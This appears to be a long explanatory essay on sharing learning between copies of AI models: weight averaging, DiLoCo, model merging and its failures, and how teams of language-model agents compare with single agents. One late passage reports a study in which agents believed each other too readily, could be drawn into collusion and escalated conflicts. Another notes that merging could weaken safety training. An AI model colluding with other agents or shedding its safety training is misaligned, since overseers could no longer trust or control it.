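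The number of bits exchanged also overstates how much information the networks share. A weight change can't hold more information about its training data than the data contains. A million tokens of English carry about 4 million bits, while a full set of changes to a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a small language model early in its training lost nothing when each number in the update took about 1 bit instead of 16. A much smaller network that trained to completion needed about 5 bits per number.

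### Ways to combine weights

Companies already use Hinton's method when they train a large model. They run M copies, give each one different text, and have each compute a gradient, g, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The software averages the gradients and changes every copy's weights, θ, in the same way:

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. All the copies are identical again before the next step, so they never diverge.

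DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each copy train alone for a number of steps, H, before it communicates. The software then averages the total changes:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_m is the m-th copy's new weights. Subtracting Δ from the old weights would give the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results with a form of momentum, which also carries over part of the previous rounds' changes. Because the copies communicate once every H steps, they send about H times less data in total.

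Engineers can also wait until training is over. They often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower task such as mathematics. The difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights is known as a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

To merge k specialists, they add the average of the task vectors back to the base model, usually multiplied by some constant c:

θ_merged = θ_base + c × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k) / k

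Suppose a weight in the base model is 0.50, and training raises it to 0.56 in a mathematics specialist and lowers it to 0.48 in a programming specialist. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, which average +0.02, so with c = 1 the merged weight is 0.52. The weight gets only a third of the change that helped with mathematics, and it moves in the wrong direction for programming. This is called interference, and it can happen at billions of weights at once.

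A cheaper form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter. In the most common type, LoRA, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two narrow matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 128 times fewer. Engineers can add several adapters' changes to the same base model, which is how the image-generator users Millidge describes blended styles. The engineers have to add the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, because averaging the B's and A's separately would also create meaningless combinations such as B₁A₂.

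### Why the networks need a common starting point

All these methods combine each weight with the weight in the same position in another network, which makes sense only if the two weights have similar functions. They usually have different functions if the networks were trained separately from random starting weights.

Suppose two networks each have two internal units and two inputs, x and y. In the first, unit 1 copies x, unit 2 copies y, and the output is 2 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2. In the second, unit 1 copies y, unit 2 copies x, and the output is 4 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2. Both networks compute 2x + 4y. But if an engineer averages their weights, each unit computes (x + y)/2, and the output becomes 3x + 3y instead of 2x + 4y.

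The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing the network's output, so the order of units in two separately trained networks will almost never match by chance. Software can sometimes reorder one network's units to match the other's, but this doesn't help if the networks have learned different features. If their layers have different sizes, simply averaging their weights is impossible.

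Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the job it had in the base model. Researchers often find that the loss stays low all along the straight line between two such models,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

for α from 0 to 1. The average is the point where α is one half. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) gives this property, called mode connectivity, as a geometric reason why averaging can work. But it isn't guaranteed, and copies that train apart for longer are less likely to have it.

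### Training one model in distant data centres

DiLoCo lets copies of a model train separately for only a short time before combining what they have learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides the model into 24 fragments. At each step, every copy sends one fragment to a central program and continues training without waiting for a reply. The program averages the fragments that arrive, giving more influence to copies that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A copy whose hardware fails can rejoin later. The copies' weights always differ slightly, but the program averages each fragment again every 24 steps.

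Eight copies of a model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. On benchmarks with images, they scored 58.8, compared with 58.7 for conventional training. Tests of models with up to 9 billion weights gave similar results.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations, conventional training across eight data centres needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while the new method needed 0.84, about 236 times less. Google DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation.

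Infrequent synchronisation sometimes reduces quality more. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), the loss on new text was 2.7233 when the copies synchronised at every step and 2.8020 with DiLoCo, about 3% higher. A method that adjusted the timing of synchronisation during training reached 2.7842 with 27% less traffic than DiLoCo.

Training can also work over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained together. Anyone could join or leave, and participants earned rewards based on the updates they sent. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. The software compressed the updates heavily, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that communication added little to the training time.

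These results are strong evidence that copies with the same training goal can share learning over modest connections. The largest of these models is far smaller than the trillion-weight models Hinton mentioned. But larger models are probably not harder to train this way, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method did better relative to conventional training as models grew.

### Merging specialists after training

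Merging is more difficult when the copies have trained separately for different tasks, though it can work well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists, in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming, from each of seven base models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They built 10,866 merged models and found that average loss followed a simple formula:

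L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, L∞ is the limit as k grows, and A and b are constants for a given base model. Merging six specialists was enough to get 90% of the improvement from merging all nine. Larger models had lower losses and needed fewer specialists to approach the limit. The merged models performed almost as well as models trained on all the subjects together, and merging took almost no computing time.

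The formula also shows a limit to Hinton's picture. With k specialists weighted equally, each one's change is scaled by 1/k, so as more join, the result approaches the base model plus their average change rather than the sum of everything they learned. Averaging gradients during training avoids much of this problem, since the copies can correct for what the last average lost before they take the next step.

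A merged model can also fail badly at some tasks even when the average loss is low. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% on every task. They also merged eight specialists based on Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

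Cao and colleagues found that the choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Their explanation is that specialists can come to represent the same input in very different ways, while a merged model has only one representation. If the specialists' representations lie up to a distance Δ apart in a space of d dimensions, they prove, under certain assumptions, that no merging method of this kind can guarantee an error below

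Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

which is close to Δ²/2 for a large model.

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged two models based on Qwen2.5-7B, one specialized in mathematics and the other in programming. Across six tests, the base model averaged 68.0, the specialized models averaged 61.5 and 64.8, and the merged model averaged 49.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the merged model scored 22.0, while the specialized models scored 84.4 and 81.8.

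Lee and colleagues measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. In the earlier example, with changes of +0.06 and −0.02, this is 0.0020 − 0.0004 = 0.0016. Their warning score combines this measure with the strength of the merge. In 22 merges, it flagged five of the seven that failed badly and none of the other 15. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that conflicts between weights barely predicted failure. The two groups used different measures and specialists, but they agree that counting changes with opposite signs is a poor way to predict failure.

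Lee and colleagues also propose a repair, PRISM, which deletes small average changes and shrinks the rest. It raised the score of the merged mathematics and programming model from 49.5 to 67.8, but left only about 2% of the original change, by size. The repaired model scored 30.2 on a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist, and was slightly better than the base model at programming. The repair therefore restores the base model's performance more than it transfers what the specialists learned.

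### Transfer time and testing time

When a merge works, moving the weights is quick. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take 16 trillion bits. At 400 gigabits per second, they arrive in 16 × 10¹² ÷ (400 × 10⁹) = 40 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, they take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Sending the changes to the weights at 5 bits each, or an adapter with 1% as many weights, takes less time.

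| Connection | All weights, 16 bits each | All changes, 5 bits each | Adapter, 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 megabits per second (typical American home) | 17 hours | 5.3 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 83 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 3 gigabits per second | 89 minutes | 28 minutes | 53 seconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 12.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

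These times assume that the connection runs at full speed and carries nothing else. Long-distance fibre can be even faster. In Reddy's simulation, one wavelength of light carried 52 billion 16-bit numbers per second over 1,000 kilometres. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 19 seconds to transfer, and one fibre can carry many wavelengths.

Suppose one copy has learned from a billion tokens of text. The text is at most 17 billion bits, so it could reach another copy in less than a twentieth of a second at 400 gigabits per second. But the second copy would then have to train on it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 6 × 10²¹ operations if the model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 70 days. Sending the weights takes longer than sending the text, but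 it avoids nearly all of this training.

Someone still has to check the result. Lee and colleagues' warning score takes about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the models' internal representations before merging them, and testing afterwards whether the merged model can combine its skills, because testing each skill separately could miss a problem.

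A thorough test might have 100,000 tasks with answers of 5,000 tokens each. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need 58 days, but 1,000 copies could finish in about 83 minutes. Extra copies can't shorten an individual task. If the merged model is supposed to manage a project for a month, the only direct test takes a month. If the model fails, the engineers have to change the merge or train the model further, and test it again. For most useful skills, testing will probably take longer than the transfer, which takes 40 seconds or 4.4 hours.

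### Copies that keep learning

Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that in May 2023 Hinton said of copies of a model that "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". This is true only if something keeps synchronising the copies. A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so its copies stay the same, but they also don't learn anything lasting from their users through their weights. If copies could keep learning on the job, a lawyer's copy and a doctor's copy would change in different ways, and after a year it might no longer be possible to combine their weights.

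Lee and colleagues tested how quickly this can happen. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. At a constant learning rate, the warning score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The copies still merged safely after a billion tokens each, and Lee and colleagues estimated that the score would reach the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion. When they instead raised the learning rate fivefold, the copies passed the threshold within another billion tokens. Each copy had improved in its own subject, but the model made by averaging them scored 35.8 on general tests, compared with 56.1 for the base model.

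One copy running at 100 tokens per second would take more than two years to process 7.5 billion tokens. A copy serving many customers at once, at 10,000 tokens per second, would take about nine days. These times are very rough because the estimate extrapolates well beyond data from one small model. They suggest that copies that learn slowly could merge every few days without trouble, while copies that learn quickly would have to merge much more often.

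*Model Merging* (2026) explains why early merging is safer. After one pass through the data with the simplest kind of training, a task vector is the gradient multiplied by a negative constant, so averaging several task vectors has the same effect as one step of joint training on all the tasks. With each further pass, a specialist's updates reflect the changes in its own weights but not those in the others', and the average becomes a less accurate approximation of joint training. In experiments, merging fully trained specialists gave no better results than merging ones that had seen their data once.

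Frequent synchronisation also has to be accurate. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that copies can tolerate some disagreement between rounds because DiLoCo's averaging resets it to zero. Reddy simulated imperfect resets in a network with 22,000 weights and found that small transmission errors that differed between sites raised the loss by 0.8% after 40 rounds and 28.6% after 640. Sending every site an exact copy of the weights every ten rounds kept the increase to about 0.9%.

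Repeated merging can also cause forgetting. Suppose a company merges its main model with one newly trained copy each month and gives both equal weight. After five more merges, the first copy's contribution has fallen to 1/32 of its original size, or about 3%. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026) proposes a method that lets the developer choose how far to move the main model towards each new one, but preserving more old knowledge means taking in less new knowledge.

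Knowledge that only one copy has is especially at risk of being lost when models are merged. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge* describes earlier work by Zaman and colleagues, who suggested that merging tends to discard information the models don't share. They saw this as a way to erase social biases or private data. It would be a serious disadvantage for a company that wants to keep what one copy learned from one customer. *Will it Merge?* (2026) tests individual pieces of knowledge by merging each update with many random sets of other updates, and finds that some pieces survive much better than others.

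Along with knowledge, merging would transfer any changes in how the model treats customers or instructions, because a task vector contains everything that training changed. Lee and colleagues warn that deleting parts of these changes could also weaken a model's safety training, an effect they didn't test for. A company that regularly combined its copies would therefore have to test their behaviour as well as their skills.

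A company could share learning between copies without merging their weights. It could keep a library of adapters and load the right one for each task. Every copy could then use every skill, but a copy that had loaded only the contract-law adapter would miss medical facts that mattered to the contract. The company could also train a new model on all the copies' records, which avoids the problem of incompatible weights but requires doing the training again.

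AIs from different companies usually have different starting points and layers that don't match, so they can't average their weights. One could still train to imitate the other's outputs, which is called distillation. This is close to how Hinton says people have to pass on their knowledge, although a model can give its student far more examples than any human teacher could.

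## Do teams of AI agents perform and act as one?

Copies of one model can share all their weights and serve the same person but still coordinate badly, for instance by doing the same job twice. Researchers have worked out mathematical conditions under which a team is equivalent to one agent. They have also studied teamwork in groups of people and, more recently, in teams of language models. The AI teams in published tests usually fall well short of acting as one agent, and a lack of bandwidth seems to explain little of the shortfall.

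### When a team is equivalent to one agent

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) models a team whose members all receive the same reward, so none can gain while another loses. At each step, every agent observes something about the world, may send messages, and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, though sending them may reduce the team's reward.

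If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, the agents can't do better than to tell each other everything they observe. No other policy, including staying silent or lying, can get the team more reward, because agents that share everything can work out which messages they would have received under the other policy and act as if they had received only those.

Once every agent has the same observations, the team faces the same problem as one agent that makes all the observations and chooses all the actions. The team doesn't need a leader, because each member can calculate the best plan for the whole team and carry out its own part, provided they all pick the same plan when several are equally good.

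This is the most precise version of the bandwidth view, but it assumes the agents share goals from the start. Free communication then gives them shared information, so they form a single decision process. The proof doesn't cover agents with different goals, which might have good reasons to lie.

Free communication also makes planning easier. Suppose two agents act for five steps, and at every step each makes one of two possible observations and takes one of two possible actions. Each agent could have any of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories of observations, and its plan needs an action for each, so it has 2⁶² possible plans. If the agents can't communicate, the best action for one depends on what the other will do after observations that the first can't see. A planner may therefore have to search through pairs of complete plans, of which there are about 2 × 10³⁷. If they communicate freely,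 they can plan as a single agent with both sets of observations. This agent has more histories, 1,364, but it can choose the best action for each one separately, starting from the last step. Each history has four combinations of actions to compare, so planning takes about 5,500 comparisons.

In general, deciding whether a team can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete, meaning that the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. With free communication, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like planning for one agent with incomplete information. It then needs only a moderate amount of memory but may still take very long to solve. If the agents' combined observations also reveal the full state of the world at all times, the problem is P-complete and can be solved fairly quickly. Communication makes no difference when every agent can see everything or when none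 can see anything.

Pynadath and Tambe also assume that agents remember everything and can immediately use whatever they receive. Language models often can't.

### How many bits a task needs

In a minimal example, two agents each see one random bit, and both must say whether the bits match. Without communication, each agent is right half the time whatever it answers, because the other bit is equally likely to match or differ. They can therefore both be right at most half the time, which they achieve by always answering that the bits match. If they exchange bits, both are always right, so a faster connection would not improve their accuracy.

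Communication complexity, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, is the study of how many bits agents must exchange to complete a task. They can often exchange far fewer bits than they hold. Suppose two agents each hold a million-bit file and want to know whether the two files together contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each agent can count the 1s in its own file and send the other a single bit that indicates whether the count is odd or even.

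Two agents that each hold a million-bit file would have to exchange about a million bits in the worst case to be certain that the files are identical. If they accept a tiny risk of error, about 20 bits are enough. They agree beforehand on 20 random selections of positions, and for each selection they compare whether their files have an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. If the files differ, each comparison has a 50% chance of revealing it, so the chance that all 20 fail to do so is less than one in a million.

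The order of messages can matter as much as their length. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tests language models on a task in which one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the table has 1,024 entries and the first agent must send its message before receiving the question, it has to send the whole table, which takes 1,024 bits. If the second agent asks first, the question takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and the answer takes 1.

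Messages also have to contain the right information. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. Each is asked how likely it is that the warehouse sent the right connector, and each honestly says 50%. They could exchange these estimates forever without learning anything. But if the first agent used a single bit to tell the second which connector was ordered, the second would know whether the right one was sent.

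Many tasks that people give to teams require members to exchange so little information that text is more than enough. For these tasks, sending internal states could save time but couldn't make a well-chosen message more useful.

### Groups of people

In 2010, Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported that groups of people have something like a general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of their two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, in groups that took turns evenly when speaking, and in groups with more women.

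Critics have disputed nearly all of this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that the members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women had no clear effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued the same year that the published data gave little support for a general factor. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups found the factor again and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill, but Woolley co-wrote it. It is still unclear how much ability a group has beyond that of its members.

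There is better evidence that groups often fail to use what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that people in a discussion tend to talk about facts they all know and neglect facts that only one of them knows. A 2012 review of 65 studies found that groups were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer when the decisive facts were split among members than when everyone had them. Lack of bandwidth can't explain this, because people in the same room could read out all their facts in a few minutes.

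Larger groups also have more connections to maintain. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Fred Brooks, who managed software projects at IBM, used this in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. A coordinator reduces the number of connections to n − 1, but all communication has to pass through that one member.

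*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of AI agents built web applications, the number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again. This measures resource use, so it doesn't show which team built the best application.

### One agent against a team with the same budget

A fair comparison of a team and a single agent must give both the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All designs had the same tools and instructions and about the same total computing budget, so each team member could do less thinking than an agent working alone. In one team design, the members worked separately and the software simply joined their answers. Others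 had a coordinator, a discussion among equals, or both.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

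The average change across all the team designs and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied enormously. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes one agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The team split these steps among three agents, although the recipe was available instantly and all three could already see the inventory. The agents used much of their budget telling each other things that a single agent would have known.

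Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In one exception among their own results, discussion among equals raised the score on office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%. Coordinators also helped somewhat by checking work. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator.

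The number of reasoning turns needed per task rose quickly with team size. A single agent took about 7 turns, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team with both a coordinator and discussion took 44. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to these averages implies that a team of six takes about 2.9 times as many turns as a team of three. They tested teams of at most nine agents, so the formula's predictions for larger teams are guesses.

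Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can read, and M is a set of messages that other agents write after reading C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. This is certainly true, but it only compares agents that could each read everything. It doesn't apply to a team that gathers new information, or to a text too long for one agent to use well.

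Tran and Kiela's experiments mostly agree with the theory. They tested four models on questions that require several facts, and limited how many tokens each system could use for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8%, while five team designs averaged 33% to 39%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team design 42.3%. When they replaced 70% of the words in the input with random ones, a team that worked step by step did better than a single agent, perhaps because breaking the problem up made it easier to ignore the noise.

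The team and the single agent also got different questions right. Out of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone answered 124 correctly that the team got wrong, and the team answered 72 correctly that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possible answers, and often drifted away from the question. The single agent scored 33%, but choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 39%. Different attempts at a problem can therefore be valuable if there is a way to identify the correct one.

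*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another study from the same year, in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. It also cites evidence that agents in a debate can talk a correct minority out of its answer.

These comparisons leave out speed. Four agents that use the same total budget as one might finish in less than half the time, and a company with a deadline might accept a slightly worse result.

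### Teams whose members have different information

A team may be necessary when no single agent can take in all the data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2 to 100 copies of a model. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, require each agent to send one result to a collector. The hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, may require every agent to hear from every other. A run counted as a full success only if all the agents gave the right answer.

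The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to one agent. The table has the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Larger teams had more data in total, so the single agent also did worse when it was given a larger team's data.

| Shares of data | Easiest tasks, one agent | Easiest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, team |
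|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent without anyone telling them to. But in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In 30% they gave conflicting answers, and in 29% they received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

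One of the failures was a larger version of the two-bit example. A hundred agents had to calculate a checksum by adding all their numbers bit by bit, modulo 2, and they gave 12 different answers. If the numbers have eight bits, the team could have done this with about 1,600 bits of communication, with each agent combining its own numbers, sending eight bits to a collector and getting eight bits back. At 4 bits per token, that is about 400 tokens, which would fit on a single page.

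Changing how the agents communicated made only a modest difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents succeeded 40% of the time when every message went to everyone, 39% with private messages, and 32% with shared files, which are the closest of the three to the global memory in *AI 2027*.

Other tests have similar results. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) describes HiddenBench, which repeats the human experiments on scattered facts with language models, and reports a large gap between teams that have to pool their facts and one agent that has them all. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that each see a different view of a maze. It considers letting them exchange only their proposed moves, which takes very little bandwidth, but suggests that they would then need to judge their own and each other's uncertainty. The example of the two connectors shows how exchanging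 conclusions can fail even when every agent judges uncertainty perfectly.

### How teams of agents break down

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of 1,642 runs by seven widely used multi-agent systems. Experts first read 150 closely and identified 14 types of failure. Of the failures in the full set, 44.2% came from flaws in the system's design, such as vague instructions or unclear roles. Another 32.3% arose between agents that withheld information, misunderstood each other or worked towards conflicting aims. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result properly.

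Only the failures between agents have much to do with communication, and a faster connection would not fix most of those. For example, an agent that doesn't realise another agent needs a fact won't share it, however fast the connection is.

In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each add a feature to the same program, and the features may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. Either agent could probably have written its own feature alone, so the difficulty was making the two fit together.

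### Large teams at AI companies

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones have managed much larger projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model wrote a compiler, a program that translates the C programming language into machine code. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The agents shared one codebase and worked without a person actively directing them.

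According to slides from UT Austin, the project took two weeks, during which the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. At 4 bits per token, each agent wrote an average of 29 bits per second, about twice the rate of a human speaker measured the same way. Much of this was presumably code and reasoning, so the agents sent each other less than that. They evidently didn't need high bandwidth to work on the same product.

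According to the same slides, the code was below expert standard, and one dependency can block all 16 agents. If every remaining task requires the same repair, 15 of the agents have to wait or duplicate the work. The project shows what a team can do, but it included no comparison with a single agent given the same budget, so it doesn't establish that the task needed a team.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents to search in parallel. Searches are easy to divide, like the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' tests. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, reports that people who run many agents start to struggle to keep up with managing, planning and reviewing the work. Some of its customers have responded by having Devins manage other Devins.

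According to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026 found that newer models such as Sonnet 5 coordinate better. But agents still tended to make the same decisions as each other, believed each other too readily, and could be drawn into collusion. They also escalated conflicts when their objectives clashed.

Copies of an AI system tend to make the same decisions, which gives them a kind of unity without communication. This helps when they need to agree, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but hurts when they need to do different things.

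### Is a group of models more than its members?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which identical behaviour is a handicap. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 63, ten agents that all choose the same number can't reach it, because their total is a multiple of ten.

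Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. The two-bit example is the purest case. Neither bit reveals anything about their sum modulo 2, and together they reveal it completely, so the synergy is one bit. For the game, one of Riedl's measures is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

where V is how far the group's total is from the target, X is one agent's choice, and the sum runs over all the agents. If S is positive, the group's result predicts its next result better than the separate contributions of its members can explain. Information that several agents have in common counts more than once in the sum, so S can be negative even when there is some synergy.

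Riedl ran 600 games, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second gave each agent a personality and background, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. After corrections for chance, synergy was above zero with all three sets. But only about 3.5% of individual games were significant at the usual 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the result depends on combining weak evidence from many games.

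The choices of three agents together predicted the group's next result better than chance only in games with the third set of instructions, and even then they predicted little more than the choices of the best two. The agents in those games also took on more distinct and lasting roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this study as an example of how to test the common claim that a team is greater than the sum of its parts.

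But success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents predicted success on its own, though groups with both did better. Riedl also didn't compare the groups with a single agent, which could choose the total itself and find the target easily by halving the range each time.

Riedl's measures show whether the parts of a group depend on each other in ways that no part reveals alone. A group can have this kind of dependence without being one agent. As Riedl points out, very simple systems can have it, and two rivals who keep reacting to each other's prices might too.

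### Narrow channels, poor use or poor division of work

Chu and Shen designed their experiments to distinguish some of these causes. They used small models and made-up tasks so they could calculate the best possible answer from any set of messages.

In a test like the connector example, agents that exchanged only probabilities were right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60. The probabilities were exactly correct, so the agents lost information by sending probabilities instead of facts. Naming a connector would have taken about as many tokens as stating a probability.

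The lookup task did show the effect of limited bandwidth. With a limit of 64 tokens, agents that sent as much of the table as would fit were right 74 times out of 100, while agents that first asked for the entry they needed were right every time. But for tables of up to 64 entries, a more compact code fitted the whole table within the same limit, and the receiving agent then got every tested case right without asking.

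With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the reader received the full table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when allowed eight times as much reasoning. In 32 of 50 exchanges with Gemma, a model from another family, the agent that knew which entry the team needed never passed that information on.

Outside such deliberately tight limits, there is little evidence that communication channels limited the teams' performance. Kim and colleagues found that the number of messages per turn had no significant effect once they accounted for other features of the teams. They also fitted a curve in which success rises with messages and levels off at about 0.4 per turn, but it predicts a score of 33% for teams with both a coordinator and discussion, which actually scored 45%. In most fair tests, passing internal states instead of text has raised accuracy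 by only a few points.

Poor division of work seems to have hurt performance most when a single agent could have done the whole job, as in Minecraft and *CooperBench*. When the data was scattered, the agents mostly failed to collect it or to calculate with it correctly. Better models could reduce both problems without any change in bandwidth, and the compiler project suggests that they already have to some extent.

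The single agent in *Silo-Bench* had all the data that a perfect connection would have delivered, so its performance suggests what a team with unlimited bandwidth could have achieved. With 100 shares of data, GPT-OSS-120B solved 10% of the hardest tasks as a single agent and none as a team. Perfect sharing would have helped, but the single agent still failed 90% of these tasks, so the model needs to get better at using information before a faster connection can help much.

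## Limits set by distance and delay

Laying a second cable between two AIs can double the bandwidth, but it won't make a signal arrive any sooner. Nothing travels faster than light, so once a signal moves at that speed, only bringing the two ends closer together reduces latency. Sending internal states instead of text changes how much information arrives but doesn't shorten this delay.

Light would take about 43 milliseconds to travel straight through the Earth along its diameter. Real signals follow the surface through optical fibre, at about two thirds of light's full speed. A message therefore takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the globe, and a round trip takes about 200. In that time, a model producing 100 tokens per second writes 20 tokens, and one producing 10,000 writes 2,000. If the reply shows that this work needs revising, the faster model has a hundred times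 as many tokens to reconsider.

| Distance between models | Round trip | Tokens written at 100 per second | At 1,000 per second | At 10,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km (one site) | 0.01 ms | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4,000 km (about the width of the United States) | 40 ms | 4 | 40 | 400 |
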